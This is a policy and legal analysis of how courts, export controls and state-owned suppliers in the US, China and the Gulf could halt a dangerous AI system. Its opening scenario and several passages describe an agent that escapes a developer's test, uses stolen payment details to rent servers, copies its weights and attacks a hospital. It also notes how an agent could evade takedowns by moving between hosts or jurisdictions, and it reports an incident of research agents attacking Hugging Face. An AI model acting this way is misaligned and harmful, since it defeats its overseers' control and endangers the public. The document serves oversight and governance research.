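Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test, rents servers from three hosting companies with stolen payment details, and copies its model's weights onto them. It then attacks a hospital. The developer can't switch this copy off because it doesn't control the servers. If the agent still depended on a model running on the developer's own servers, the developer could cut it off without a court order.

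The hospital first has to find someone to sue, because software can't be a defendant. It could sue the John Does who control the rented accounts, and a judge might well accept this at first, when nobody knows who is behind the attack. But the computer-fraud law punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and racketeering law requires a pattern of crimes. If it turned out that no person had directed the agent, claims under both laws would be hard to sustain, and so would any order that relied on them.

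The developer would be a better defendant. The hospital could sue it for negligence in letting the agent escape, a claim that doesn't require proof that anyone meant harm. The judge could then order the developer to help stop the agent and use the All Writs Act to direct the three hosts to disable its servers. The developer would have good reason to agree, since its liability grows with each new victim and its weights are on someone else's machines. An order that both sides accept could be ready in hours. But this approach is untested. None of the cases on Microsoft's list involved an AI acting without a person behind it.

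Proving injury would be much easier, because an emergency response to a serious intrusion costs far more than $5,000. A hospital without experienced lawyers could also sue alongside a larger organization, as Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, did with Microsoft against RaccoonO365. But a court would probably turn away someone who merely believes that a model is dangerous, because that person hasn't suffered an injury, so the method works only against an AI that is already attacking people.

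An American court order can reach hosts across the country, as the TrickBot order did. Foreign defendants are not a major obstacle if they use American services. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) against Storm-2139 argued that a Virginia court had power over the foreign defendants because they used an Amazon server there and web addresses ending in .org and .net, whose registries are in Virginia.

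A foreign host is harder to reach with a court order. Microsoft can often get around this by seizing a domain name through an American registry, which cuts infected computers off from a control server wherever it is. That would be less effective against the agent attacking the hospital, because an agent can connect directly to IP addresses and losing a domain name doesn't stop a model that is already running. The hospital would need help from the foreign host or from a court in the host's country, so the agent could gain days by renting from a company in a country with slow courts.

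### Whether a day is fast enough

Even the fastest orders take about a day, and companies then need time to carry them out. In the 2020 phishing case, Microsoft filed on June 30 and got its order on July 1, but the judge gave American registries five business days to act, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*. For an AI attack, a judge could set a one-hour deadline, and a cloud operator could meet it because cloud operators can stop machines within minutes.

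Before seeking a court order, the victim has to work out what to ask for. Microsoft discovered the Storm-2139 abuse in late July 2024 and sued almost five months later. It says AI tools helped it analyze Amadey and StealC in minutes instead of hours or days, so this stage may be getting shorter. But investigators still have to connect an attack to particular machines well enough to convince a judge.

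Suppose Hugging Face had asked a court for an order on July 16, 2026, the day it disclosed the attack on its systems, and won it the next day. The order would have come four days too late to prevent the break-in, but six days before OpenAI had, by its own account, shut down nearly all the models involved.

The order would have targeted the wrong machines, though. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to the agents' relay on Modal, but it couldn't have named OpenAI's test environment because it didn't know OpenAI was involved.

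An AI could also adapt faster than TrickBot's operators did. If it can rent a new server in ten minutes, an order that lists particular addresses may be out of date before the judge signs it. The hospital would want the power to report new addresses without another hearing. But the TrickBot clause applied only to companies the order already covered, so the hospital would have to return to court if the agent moved to a fourth host. Stopping it for good might require payment companies and identity checks to block it from renting servers.

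### When the developer contests the order

The case is different if a well-known developer is running the AI on its own account and refuses to stop it. The hospital then has an obvious defendant with an address, assets and lawyers. It should first ask for an order against the developer, because the developer can stop one model while leaving others running and risks fines for contempt if it disobeys. The hospital could also ask for an order against the hosts, in case the developer doesn't comply in time.

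A judge would be much less willing to decide such a case in secret. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, someone seeking a restraining order without notice must show that serious harm would occur before the other side could be heard, and their lawyer must explain why notice shouldn't be required. Microsoft can argue that criminals would move their servers if warned. That argument is weaker against a developer with a large office in San Francisco, whose lawyers the judge could reach by telephone within an hour or two.

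Those lawyers could argue that the agent isn't the developer's, that engineers have already fixed the problem, or that the order is too broad. In the BadBox case, the court found no legitimate reason to let the defendants keep spreading malware. But a developer's cluster may be running both an attack and a service that millions of people pay for, so the judge would have to weigh the harm to those customers. If the judge granted a preliminary injunction, the developer could appeal immediately.

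The developer could also ask for a large bond. Rule 65 generally requires a plaintiff to put up money in case the court later finds the order wrongful. Lubin and Marinotti found that judges set bonds of $50,000 to $250,000 in Microsoft's cases. If an order stopped a third of Anthropic's sales, $250,000 would cover less than nine minutes of the loss. Few hospitals could post a bond large enough to cover two weeks. The judge may set a lower bond, but the developer would then have little hope of compensation if the order was a mistake.

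Court-ordered takedowns are quickest against anonymous attackers, who rarely appear in court, and slowest against a large developer, which will. This is mostly reasonable, because a developer is more likely to have a real defense and a mistaken halt would hurt more people. An order covering only a few machines would weaken the developer's objections and reduce the bond.

### Checks on the plaintiff

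Lubin and Marinotti, both law professors at Indiana University, think courts approve these takedowns too easily. Judges see a technical list of addresses, hear from only one side and have little ability to tell whether the list is right. The temporary order also tends to settle the matter, since the servers are gone long before any trial. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a case against a network called Necurs, the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York issued a default judgment, which a court can give when defendants don't respond. The judgment came almost 18 months after the preliminary injunction.

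Courts do have safeguards. A restraining order issued without notice normally lasts no more than 14 days. A judge can extend it, as in the BadBox case, where it ran for 28 days, but the defendant can ask on two days' notice to have it lifted. Some judges question how far their powers go. In *Boyko v. Kondratiev*, the US District Court for the District of Arizona asked two plaintiffs to explain its authority to bind a registrar that wasn't a party to the case, then granted only part of the order they sought. The BadBox injunction asked hosts to move any unrelated content to new domains and notify its owners.

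Most of these safeguards depend on somebody objecting. Criminals don't, but No-IP did, and it got its domains back within days. An AI developer or a cloud provider would also object. The greater danger is to their customers, who may not learn about the order until their service stops. Those customers also have little prospect of compensation, since even a $250,000 bond would have come to about five cents for each innocent subdomain in the No-IP case.

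Lubin and Marinotti suggest letting hosts take part in the proceedings and having independent experts advise the judge. Including hosts seems especially useful for AI, because a host can say which other customers share the machines and whether it could disconnect 20 servers instead of a whole cluster. The host could join a sealed hearing by telephone without alerting the attacker. Hearing from the host might add an hour or two, and it would probably have prevented the No-IP outage.

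The objection to Microsoft's motives is harder to answer with procedural rules. Microsoft brings cases over attacks that harm Microsoft, as the law requires, so attacks that hurt only people without such a legal team may go unanswered. Lubin and Marinotti also worry that Microsoft's success makes Congress less likely to build a proper public system. In AI, the conflict of interest would be greater because Microsoft sells its own models and owns part of OpenAI. If it asked for a secret order to shut down Anthropic's servers, the judge should want to hear from Anthropic first, however strong the evidence looked.

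## Cutting off foreign customers under US law

The US government can make an American company cut off foreign customers within hours, without asking a judge first. Two main laws allow this, one authorizing sanctions and the other export controls. In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. But both laws are about foreign people, companies and countries, so they give the government little power over a dangerous AI that Americans run on American servers.

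### Sanctions and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad, then freeze property and ban dealings with the people or organizations behind it. The Treasury Department runs most of these sanctions. They bind American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under American law, and anyone on American soil. If the Treasury puts a foreign AI company on its main sanctions list, an American cloud provider generally has to stop serving it, even if their contract requires the service to continue.

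Export controls depend more on the product than on who sells it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export license. The rules still apply to a controlled chip after it is sold, so they can bind a Malaysian company that has never dealt with the US government.

Under either law, willfully continuing to serve a banned customer can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties generally don't require proof of intent and can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a provider that earned $50 million from a banned customer could owe $100 million.

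Companies often cut off more customers than the law requires, because cutting off a customer unnecessarily loses some revenue, while failing to cut one off when required can lead to prosecution. Separating foreign users from domestic ones accurately is also hard. If a service has 3 million foreign users and its nationality check catches 99 percent of them, 30,000 still get through, and the government could treat each one as a violation. A company with only hours to comply may find it safer to shut out everyone.

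### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, the White House released an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government over new frontier models. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company that it needs a license, effective immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

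Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. Within hours it disabled both for everyone, because it couldn't reliably determine its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans.

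The two sides disagreed about the danger posed by the way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had reportedly found. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI official, attributed the discovery only to a “highly credible trusted partner” of both Anthropic and the government. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He also said that the weakness could help someone build a working cyberweapon and that the order was a last resort. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

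Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access in two steps. On June 26 he exempted certain “trusted partners” and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply Mythos to a group of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption didn't mention Fable, the model Amazon had reportedly tested. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

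The government took two weeks to exempt people who defend hospitals and power grids, which it could have done in the first letter. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, criticized the lack of any warning or transition period and argued that the order had hurt cyber defenders. This harm is the strongest reason to think the order was badly designed, whether Sacks or Anthropic was right about the weakness.

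### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's stated concern was misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

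Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's authority plausible, but he wrote before the letter's legal basis was public. He thought it depended on what the government meant to control:

- A model's weights fit export law best, because they are a technology that someone could copy and take abroad. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would reach foreign employees and not ordinary users.
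- Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build software for cyberattacks. To justify banning all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.
- Access to the running model is the broadest target and the weakest fit. Export controls haven't traditionally applied when a foreigner uses American software over the internet.

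The law firm Mayer Brown was more doubtful. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code, and all three were still on its website. The regulations also define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't name any such item in his letter. The military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick applied the license requirement to every foreigner. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that.

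Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government has withdrawn the order, so the court may never decide whether it was lawful. Commerce could then send a similar letter to another developer, which would have to comply before contesting it.

Rozenshtein also objected more broadly to how the government made the decision, describing a “standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts.” The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A government with a purely technical concern would have had good reason to look at those models too, though that doesn't prove the order was a punishment.

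Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* similarly complains that the administration had just chosen a voluntary review system and then used the “fastest and least answerable instrument it had.”

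### Why Commerce wrote to the developer

The Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic, not to the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing. This was the simplest way to reach every user, since each cloud provider could have stopped only what it hosted.

If the developer refused to comply, a valid order to its cloud provider would still be useful because it would remove much of the provider's contractual risk, even under a contract as strict as CoreWeave's with OpenAI. But export law would have to cover the service, and renting American machines to an American company isn't normally an export.

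### Renting chips from abroad

In November 2026 BIS extended export controls to cloud services that let customers use chips in someone else's data center. BIS aimed to close a gap in its rules on China, which barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips but apparently let them rent time on those chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips while demand in China fell.

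The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule treats companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries the same way.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure of computing power. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Colossus 1 in Memphis has nearly 300 times as many.

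The limit applies to all such customers together. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 300 H100s to each of three Chinese companies. The total of 900 is over the limit, so the operator needs a license unless it drops one of them. It couldn't avoid the limit by splitting the customers between two sites if the sites work as one system. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, such as on shopping sites and social media.

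BIS also applies its export rule to chips already installed abroad, by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer" within the foreign country, even though no chip moves. The Malaysian operator would therefore need a license if its Chinese business grew past the limit years after it bought the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and that data centers run by American companies are not exempt.

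Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Without one, they must stop or, in the rule's words, “face future export restrictions.” The threat of restrictions gives the US government power even over foreign operators it can't easily prosecute, because an AI data center that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers report their shipments each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a license requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule gives chip exporters another reason to want the location checks that Nvidia now requires of some customers, but it doesn't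 let BIS switch anything off.

### Pressure to drop lawful customers

The November rule is more precise than the June order, but it still encourages operators to drop lawful customers. Before shipping, a chip exporter must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter must also look beyond the direct customer. Holland & Knight explains that a license may be needed if a customer from an unrestricted country is training a model for a Chinese company.

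Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 chips from the Malaysian operator to train models for clients it won't name. Even if none of them are Chinese, exporters may refuse to sell the operator more chips if it keeps the start-up as a customer, so the operator will probably ask the start-up to name its clients or leave.

BIS has also made past conduct riskier by claiming that an October 2023 rule already required a license if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing. It advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable," and they are hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance that providing computing capacity isn't subject to export rules.

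In both June and November, BIS departed from guidance that cloud companies had relied on for years. A provider can reasonably conclude that following the published guidance isn't enough to protect it and that it should drop any customer the US government might later object to.

It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to make the whole November rule. It had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by November 18, according to WilmerHale. If the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, without passing it, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

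The rule may also have lacked full support inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as “written by and at the direction of” the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, which dated from January 2025 and were never enforced. The government had claimed power over access to a running model in June, then removed weights from its control list in November, although Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law. The government could still send a developer another "is informed" letter, because the provisions Lutnick used in June don't depend on the repealed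 rule.

### Would a European cloud be safer?

CEPA reports that the June order angered Europeans, who lost access to both models because of an American decision they had no say in. They could depend less on Washington by using a sovereign cloud, which is designed to keep data and operations under local control. How much that would help depends on what the customer fears losing.

A foreign company can lose its American cloud service under US law even if its data is stored in its own country. If the Treasury put a German company on its main sanctions list, an American provider would have to cut it off, even if the provider served it from a data center in Frankfurt. If a German subsidiary ran the data center, the sanctions might not directly bind it, because many American programs don't directly cover separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. But the American parent and its staff couldn't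 help serve the company, and a subsidiary that relies on them for software and support couldn't easily continue alone.

The German company would be better protected if Europeans owned and ran the cloud without help from an American company. But the cloud would probably still use American chips, and export rules apply to those chips no matter who owns them. The November rule wouldn't affect a European cloud with few or no Chinese customers, but it shows that BIS is willing to regulate how foreign companies use chips they already have. A European operator also can't escape that rule by building American chips into its own servers. BIS doesn't allow the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts if the operator knows of a prohibited use.

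No European data center could have preserved access to Fable in June, because the order covered foreign users everywhere. The company would have needed a European model, or one with published weights that it could run on its own machines. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that US export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, repeated cut-offs would push customers abroad toward models that the US government can't withdraw, and each new order would affect fewer foreign customers.

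### Why a foreign cut-off is not a safety halt

The two American measures of 2026 differ greatly in speed and precision.

| Measure | Who had to act | Time to comply | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Immediately, and Anthropic did so within hours | Every user, though the order covered only foreigners |
| November rule, for existing services | Operators of foreign data centers | 90 days | Companies from China and other restricted countries, if the operator is over the limit and has no license |

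The June order took effect fast enough to stop a public model from helping with an attack that lasts days, like the one on Hugging Face. The November rule is much better targeted, but BIS took more than a year to replace the AI Diffusion Rule after dropping it in May 2025. An emergency order could be both fast and well targeted only if companies could already sort their users.

Even a fast and precise export order would be the wrong way to stop most dangerous AI. If Commerce had sent OpenAI the same kind of letter as soon as its agents reached the internet in July, there would have been no foreign customers to cut off, because the agents mostly ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI would have had to keep its foreign employees away from the model, but its American employees could have continued the tests and the agents could have continued the attack.

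The letter might even have made the agents harder to stop by locking out engineers who understood them. Rozenshtein warned that an order covering Anthropic's foreign employees could likewise exclude researchers needed to fix the model. The government seems to have accepted this point by June 26, when it restored access for those employees.

Developers now have a reason to check nationality, so the next order of this kind may leave Americans' access intact. That would be fairer to Americans and closer to the purpose of export law. But if the danger came from the model itself, such an order wouldn't stop it, because the model would keep running in the United States.

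## State direction in China and the Gulf

The Chinese government can order a cloud company, a telecom carrier and a power company to respond to the same emergency, so it doesn't depend on each supplier choosing to act. The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have similar power through companies that their states own or control. But there is no public record of any of these governments making a supplier halt an AI system because the system was dangerous.

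A government can direct a supplier in four ways:

- Ownership: the state appoints the managers, as China does at State Grid, its largest power company.
- Legal command: a law obliges the supplier to follow official orders, whoever owns it.
- Informal influence: Party officials or members of a royal family make their wishes known without issuing an order.
- Foreign licenses: another government controls something the supplier can't replace, such as American AI chips.

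### China's Cybersecurity Law

An amended version of the Cybersecurity Law, China's main law on computer networks, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* explains that the amendments changed the penalties and extended the law's reach abroad but left network operators' duties unchanged. Under Article 76, a network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services on one. That includes Alibaba Cloud, the telecom carriers and most AI developers.

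Suppose an agent is attacking a hospital from machines rented from Alibaba Cloud. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation, shows how the law would apply:

- Article 29 forbids anyone to give technical support to a network intrusion they know about. AWS's standard terms let it suspend the attacker, but Alibaba Cloud would have a legal duty to stop helping.
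- Article 27 requires operators to respond to incidents immediately and report them.
- Article 57 lets officials require operators to take technical measures that stop the harm from spreading.
- Article 58 lets provincial or national officials summon the head of an operator over a serious risk, even before an attack. The operator must then fix the problem.
- Article 60 lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region.

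Article 60 is the bluntest of these powers. Cutting a region off from the internet would stop the attack on the hospital, but a training run inside a data center there could continue. Before the law existed, China had already restricted internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009.

Separate incident-reporting measures took effect on November 1, 2025, and cover both ordinary network operators and critical infrastructure operators, according to ThreatCluster's *China Implements New Cybersecurity Regulations in 2026*. Critical infrastructure operators must report the more serious incidents within one hour, and most other operators must do so within four. Officials could therefore learn of an attack the day it was noticed, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that they were investigating the same incident.

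The penalties suggest that the state worries most about banned information. Under Article 66, a company that knowingly helps with an intrusion can lose its gains and be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $147,000). Under Article 69, a company that fails to stop banned information can be fined up to 10 million yuan and lose its operating license. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found the same emphasis on content in China's AI rules.

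### Generative AI and emergency law

China's 2023 measures on generative AI let the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, block a model's public release. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must register and pass a security assessment before its launch. But Article 2 exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. If a Chinese developer had a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, the measures wouldn't cover it.

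The broadest powers come from the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), which covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents. Officials would have to fit an AI attack into one of these categories, and their choice would affect what they could do. After an accident, Article 73 lets them restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activity that could make the harm worse, but it doesn't list cutting off electricity. Article 74, on public security incidents, lets them control the supply of electricity in a particular area.

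The government can also direct power companies under the Energy Law. Article 54 lets it direct energy supply during an energy emergency and requires companies to comply, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy Law* (2025). Like the US Energy Secretary's emergency powers, this power is limited to energy emergencies, which don't include an AI attack on a hospital.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. Non-binding guidelines from September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues propose that compute providers cut off hardware during a loss of control, and they describe China's preparations as underdeveloped.

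### Who would give the order

| Supplier | Owner | Who could order it to act | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, a publicly traded company | CAC, the industry ministry or the police, or the government leading an emergency response | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 57 and 58; Emergency Response Law, Article 73 |
| Huawei's cloud | Huawei, which says its employees own it | The same bodies | The same articles |
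| China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom | Mostly the central government | The industry ministry, or the State Council for a regional cutoff | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 57 and 60 |
| State Grid | The central government | The government leading an emergency response, or energy officials in an energy emergency | Emergency Response Law, Article 74; Energy Law, Article 54 |

Huawei also designs AI chips, but these laws don't specifically provide for disabling a chip after its sale. An official would send a shutdown order to the chip's operator.

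Emergency orders would normally come first from the county government. Under Article 17 of China's Emergency Response Law, the county must act at once and report upward, and a higher government takes over if the county can't cope. The State Council, led by the premier, handles the worst emergencies. Article 78 requires companies in the area to obey, and Article 98 provides for penalties if they don't.

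The Communist Party can also act more directly. The CAC is the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and the Party chooses the heads of State Grid and the three carriers. An executive whose career depends on the Party may obey a phone call before any written order arrives. The Party has less control over who runs Alibaba, but regulators have many other ways to hurt a company that ignores them.

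### Direction in practice

China has often directed technology companies, but not in response to an AI emergency, and its best-known orders concern purchases. After the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that November that data centers with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones. These orders limited what companies could buy and install, but didn't stop a model that was already running.

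In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators soon limited its use in state-owned companies and government agencies over data security, according to Zhang and colleagues. A government cybersecurity body had warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. This shows Beijing is willing to restrain a popular AI tool, but the restriction covered only some users and responded to a risk rather than an attack in progress.

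In June 2025, several competing Chinese companies disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exam to prevent cheating. It is unclear whether officials ordered this. The episode shows that competitors in China can turn off the same feature at the same time for a few days. American cloud providers might hesitate to arrange this for fear of antitrust law.

The closest precedent for cutting the power comes from bitcoin mining. In June 2021 officials in Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within days. China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from more than 40 percent that spring to zero in July, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By September it was back at 22 percent, and the Cambridge researchers thought some miners had carried on in secret. Thousands of AI accelerators in one building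 would be harder to hide than scattered mining machines, but a finished model might need only a few servers to run.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW computing site near Abu Dhabi, is the first phase of a campus that could reach 5 GW. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that people often confuse the two. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

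The first 200 MW consists of two buildings by Khazna, G42's data-center company. Khazna expected to hand over capacity to customers in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed, so the site may not yet have a frontier model to halt.

| Part of the site | Who controls it | What they could stop |
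|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Khazna runs the buildings; the terms for the land are unclear | All computing in a building, by opening the breakers |
| Electricity | State-backed companies, including EWEC and TAQA | The grid supply, but not on-site backup |
| Chips | Nvidia, under US export licenses | New deliveries |
| Computers | OpenAI and Oracle, according to the 2025 plan | A single model or everything they run |
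| Other tenants | Names not public | Their own work |

Three of these companies could each stop the computing in the first phase without help. OpenAI could withdraw one model, Oracle could presumably shut down the machines it operates, and Khazna could cut the power inside its buildings. The power companies probably couldn't do it alone if the buildings have enough backup power. Only OpenAI could also withdraw the same model from all its American sites, including the much larger campus in Abilene, Texas.

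The Abu Dhabi government doesn't need a special AI law to use this power, because it can act through the companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the landlord. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI, the main tenant. He could probably arrange a halt with a few phone calls, but that would interrupt a business in which the state has a large stake.

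The US government has a different kind of power over the site because it licenses exports of the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department said it had approved exports to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that G42 met security and reporting requirements. If each chip and its share of the server use roughly 2 kW, the full number would need about 70 MW, about a third of the site's initial 200 MW. American operators can get their own licenses. The UAE's ambassador said in May 2026 that the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

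The full license terms aren't public, and no emergency shutdown condition is known. Refusing new licenses would slow the campus without turning off chips already there. But Washington could also give orders to OpenAI and Oracle, which are American companies. Export law applies more readily to this site than to a data center in Texas, because the chips are abroad and many of the users will probably be foreign. The ambassador also said that the UAE was “all in on American tech” and not hedging, so it would have few alternatives if Washington cut it off.

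The most dramatic interruption to computing in the UAE so far came in March 2026, when Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers there and disrupted their power. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the 5 GW plan into a network of smaller sites, with duplicated power and cooling and some facilities underground. That would protect the computing from missiles, but it would also make it harder for any one building manager or power company to shut the computing down.

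### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has an even shorter chain of command. Its main AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. The fund also owns most of the country's main electricity company and of stc, its largest telecom carrier. As the fund's chairman, the crown prince could therefore direct a data-center company, a carrier and a utility without using his powers as prime minister.

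Humain depends on the same American chips. The Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain on the same day it approved G42's chips, under similar conditions. The US government's influence over day-to-day operation is likely to vary by site. Humain plans to run some data centers itself, and at those sites Washington could withhold chips but would have no American operator to give orders to. Humain has also announced a 500 MW data center with Musk's xAI, which would have to obey a valid American order.

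### State and private control

The same attack on a hospital would put three hosts in quite different positions.

| | AWS in Virginia | Alibaba Cloud in Hangzhou | Khazna in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to act | May suspend under its standard terms | Must stop helping once it knows, and must obey official orders | Tenant contracts aren't public, but the state could protect it |
| Knowledge | Probably a report from the victim | The same, or a warning from the regulator | Less than the companies operating the computers |
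| Main fear | Losing a customer or a lawsuit | Angering the government | Angering Abu Dhabi or losing American partners |
| Reach | Its own machines | Its own machines, but officials can order other clouds to act too | Its own buildings |

Some people claim that state direction makes a halt faster and more certain, because suppliers obey. Others claim that it makes a halt less likely, because the state wants the technology. Both can be true, because the chance of a full halt is the chance that the government orders it multiplied by the chance that every supplier then carries out the order. State direction can lower the first chance and raise the second.

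In the earlier example, four private clouds responding to the same evidence had a 58 percent chance of all acting. If a state's suppliers all obey 95 percent of the time, the government must give the order in at least 61 percent of emergencies for state direction to be more reliable. If it gives the order half the time, the chance of a full halt is about 48 percent, lower than with the private clouds.

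There is good evidence that suppliers obey. Sichuan's power companies, for example, had only days to cut off the mining projects. But state direction isn't always faster than an American order. Anthropic disabled two models for everyone within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter in June, and the US government owned none of the companies involved.

It's harder to judge how willing these governments would be to shut AI down. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits China to supporting AI research and building computing power. In the UAE, the full campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reports that the minister called it something “no one has the audacity to dream of.” In November the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan its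 production. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's crown prince attended the signing, and that Abu Dhabi investment bodies made separate deals with OpenAI that include AI for public administration. Turning off a model will be harder for a government that relies on it to run its oil industry and its offices.

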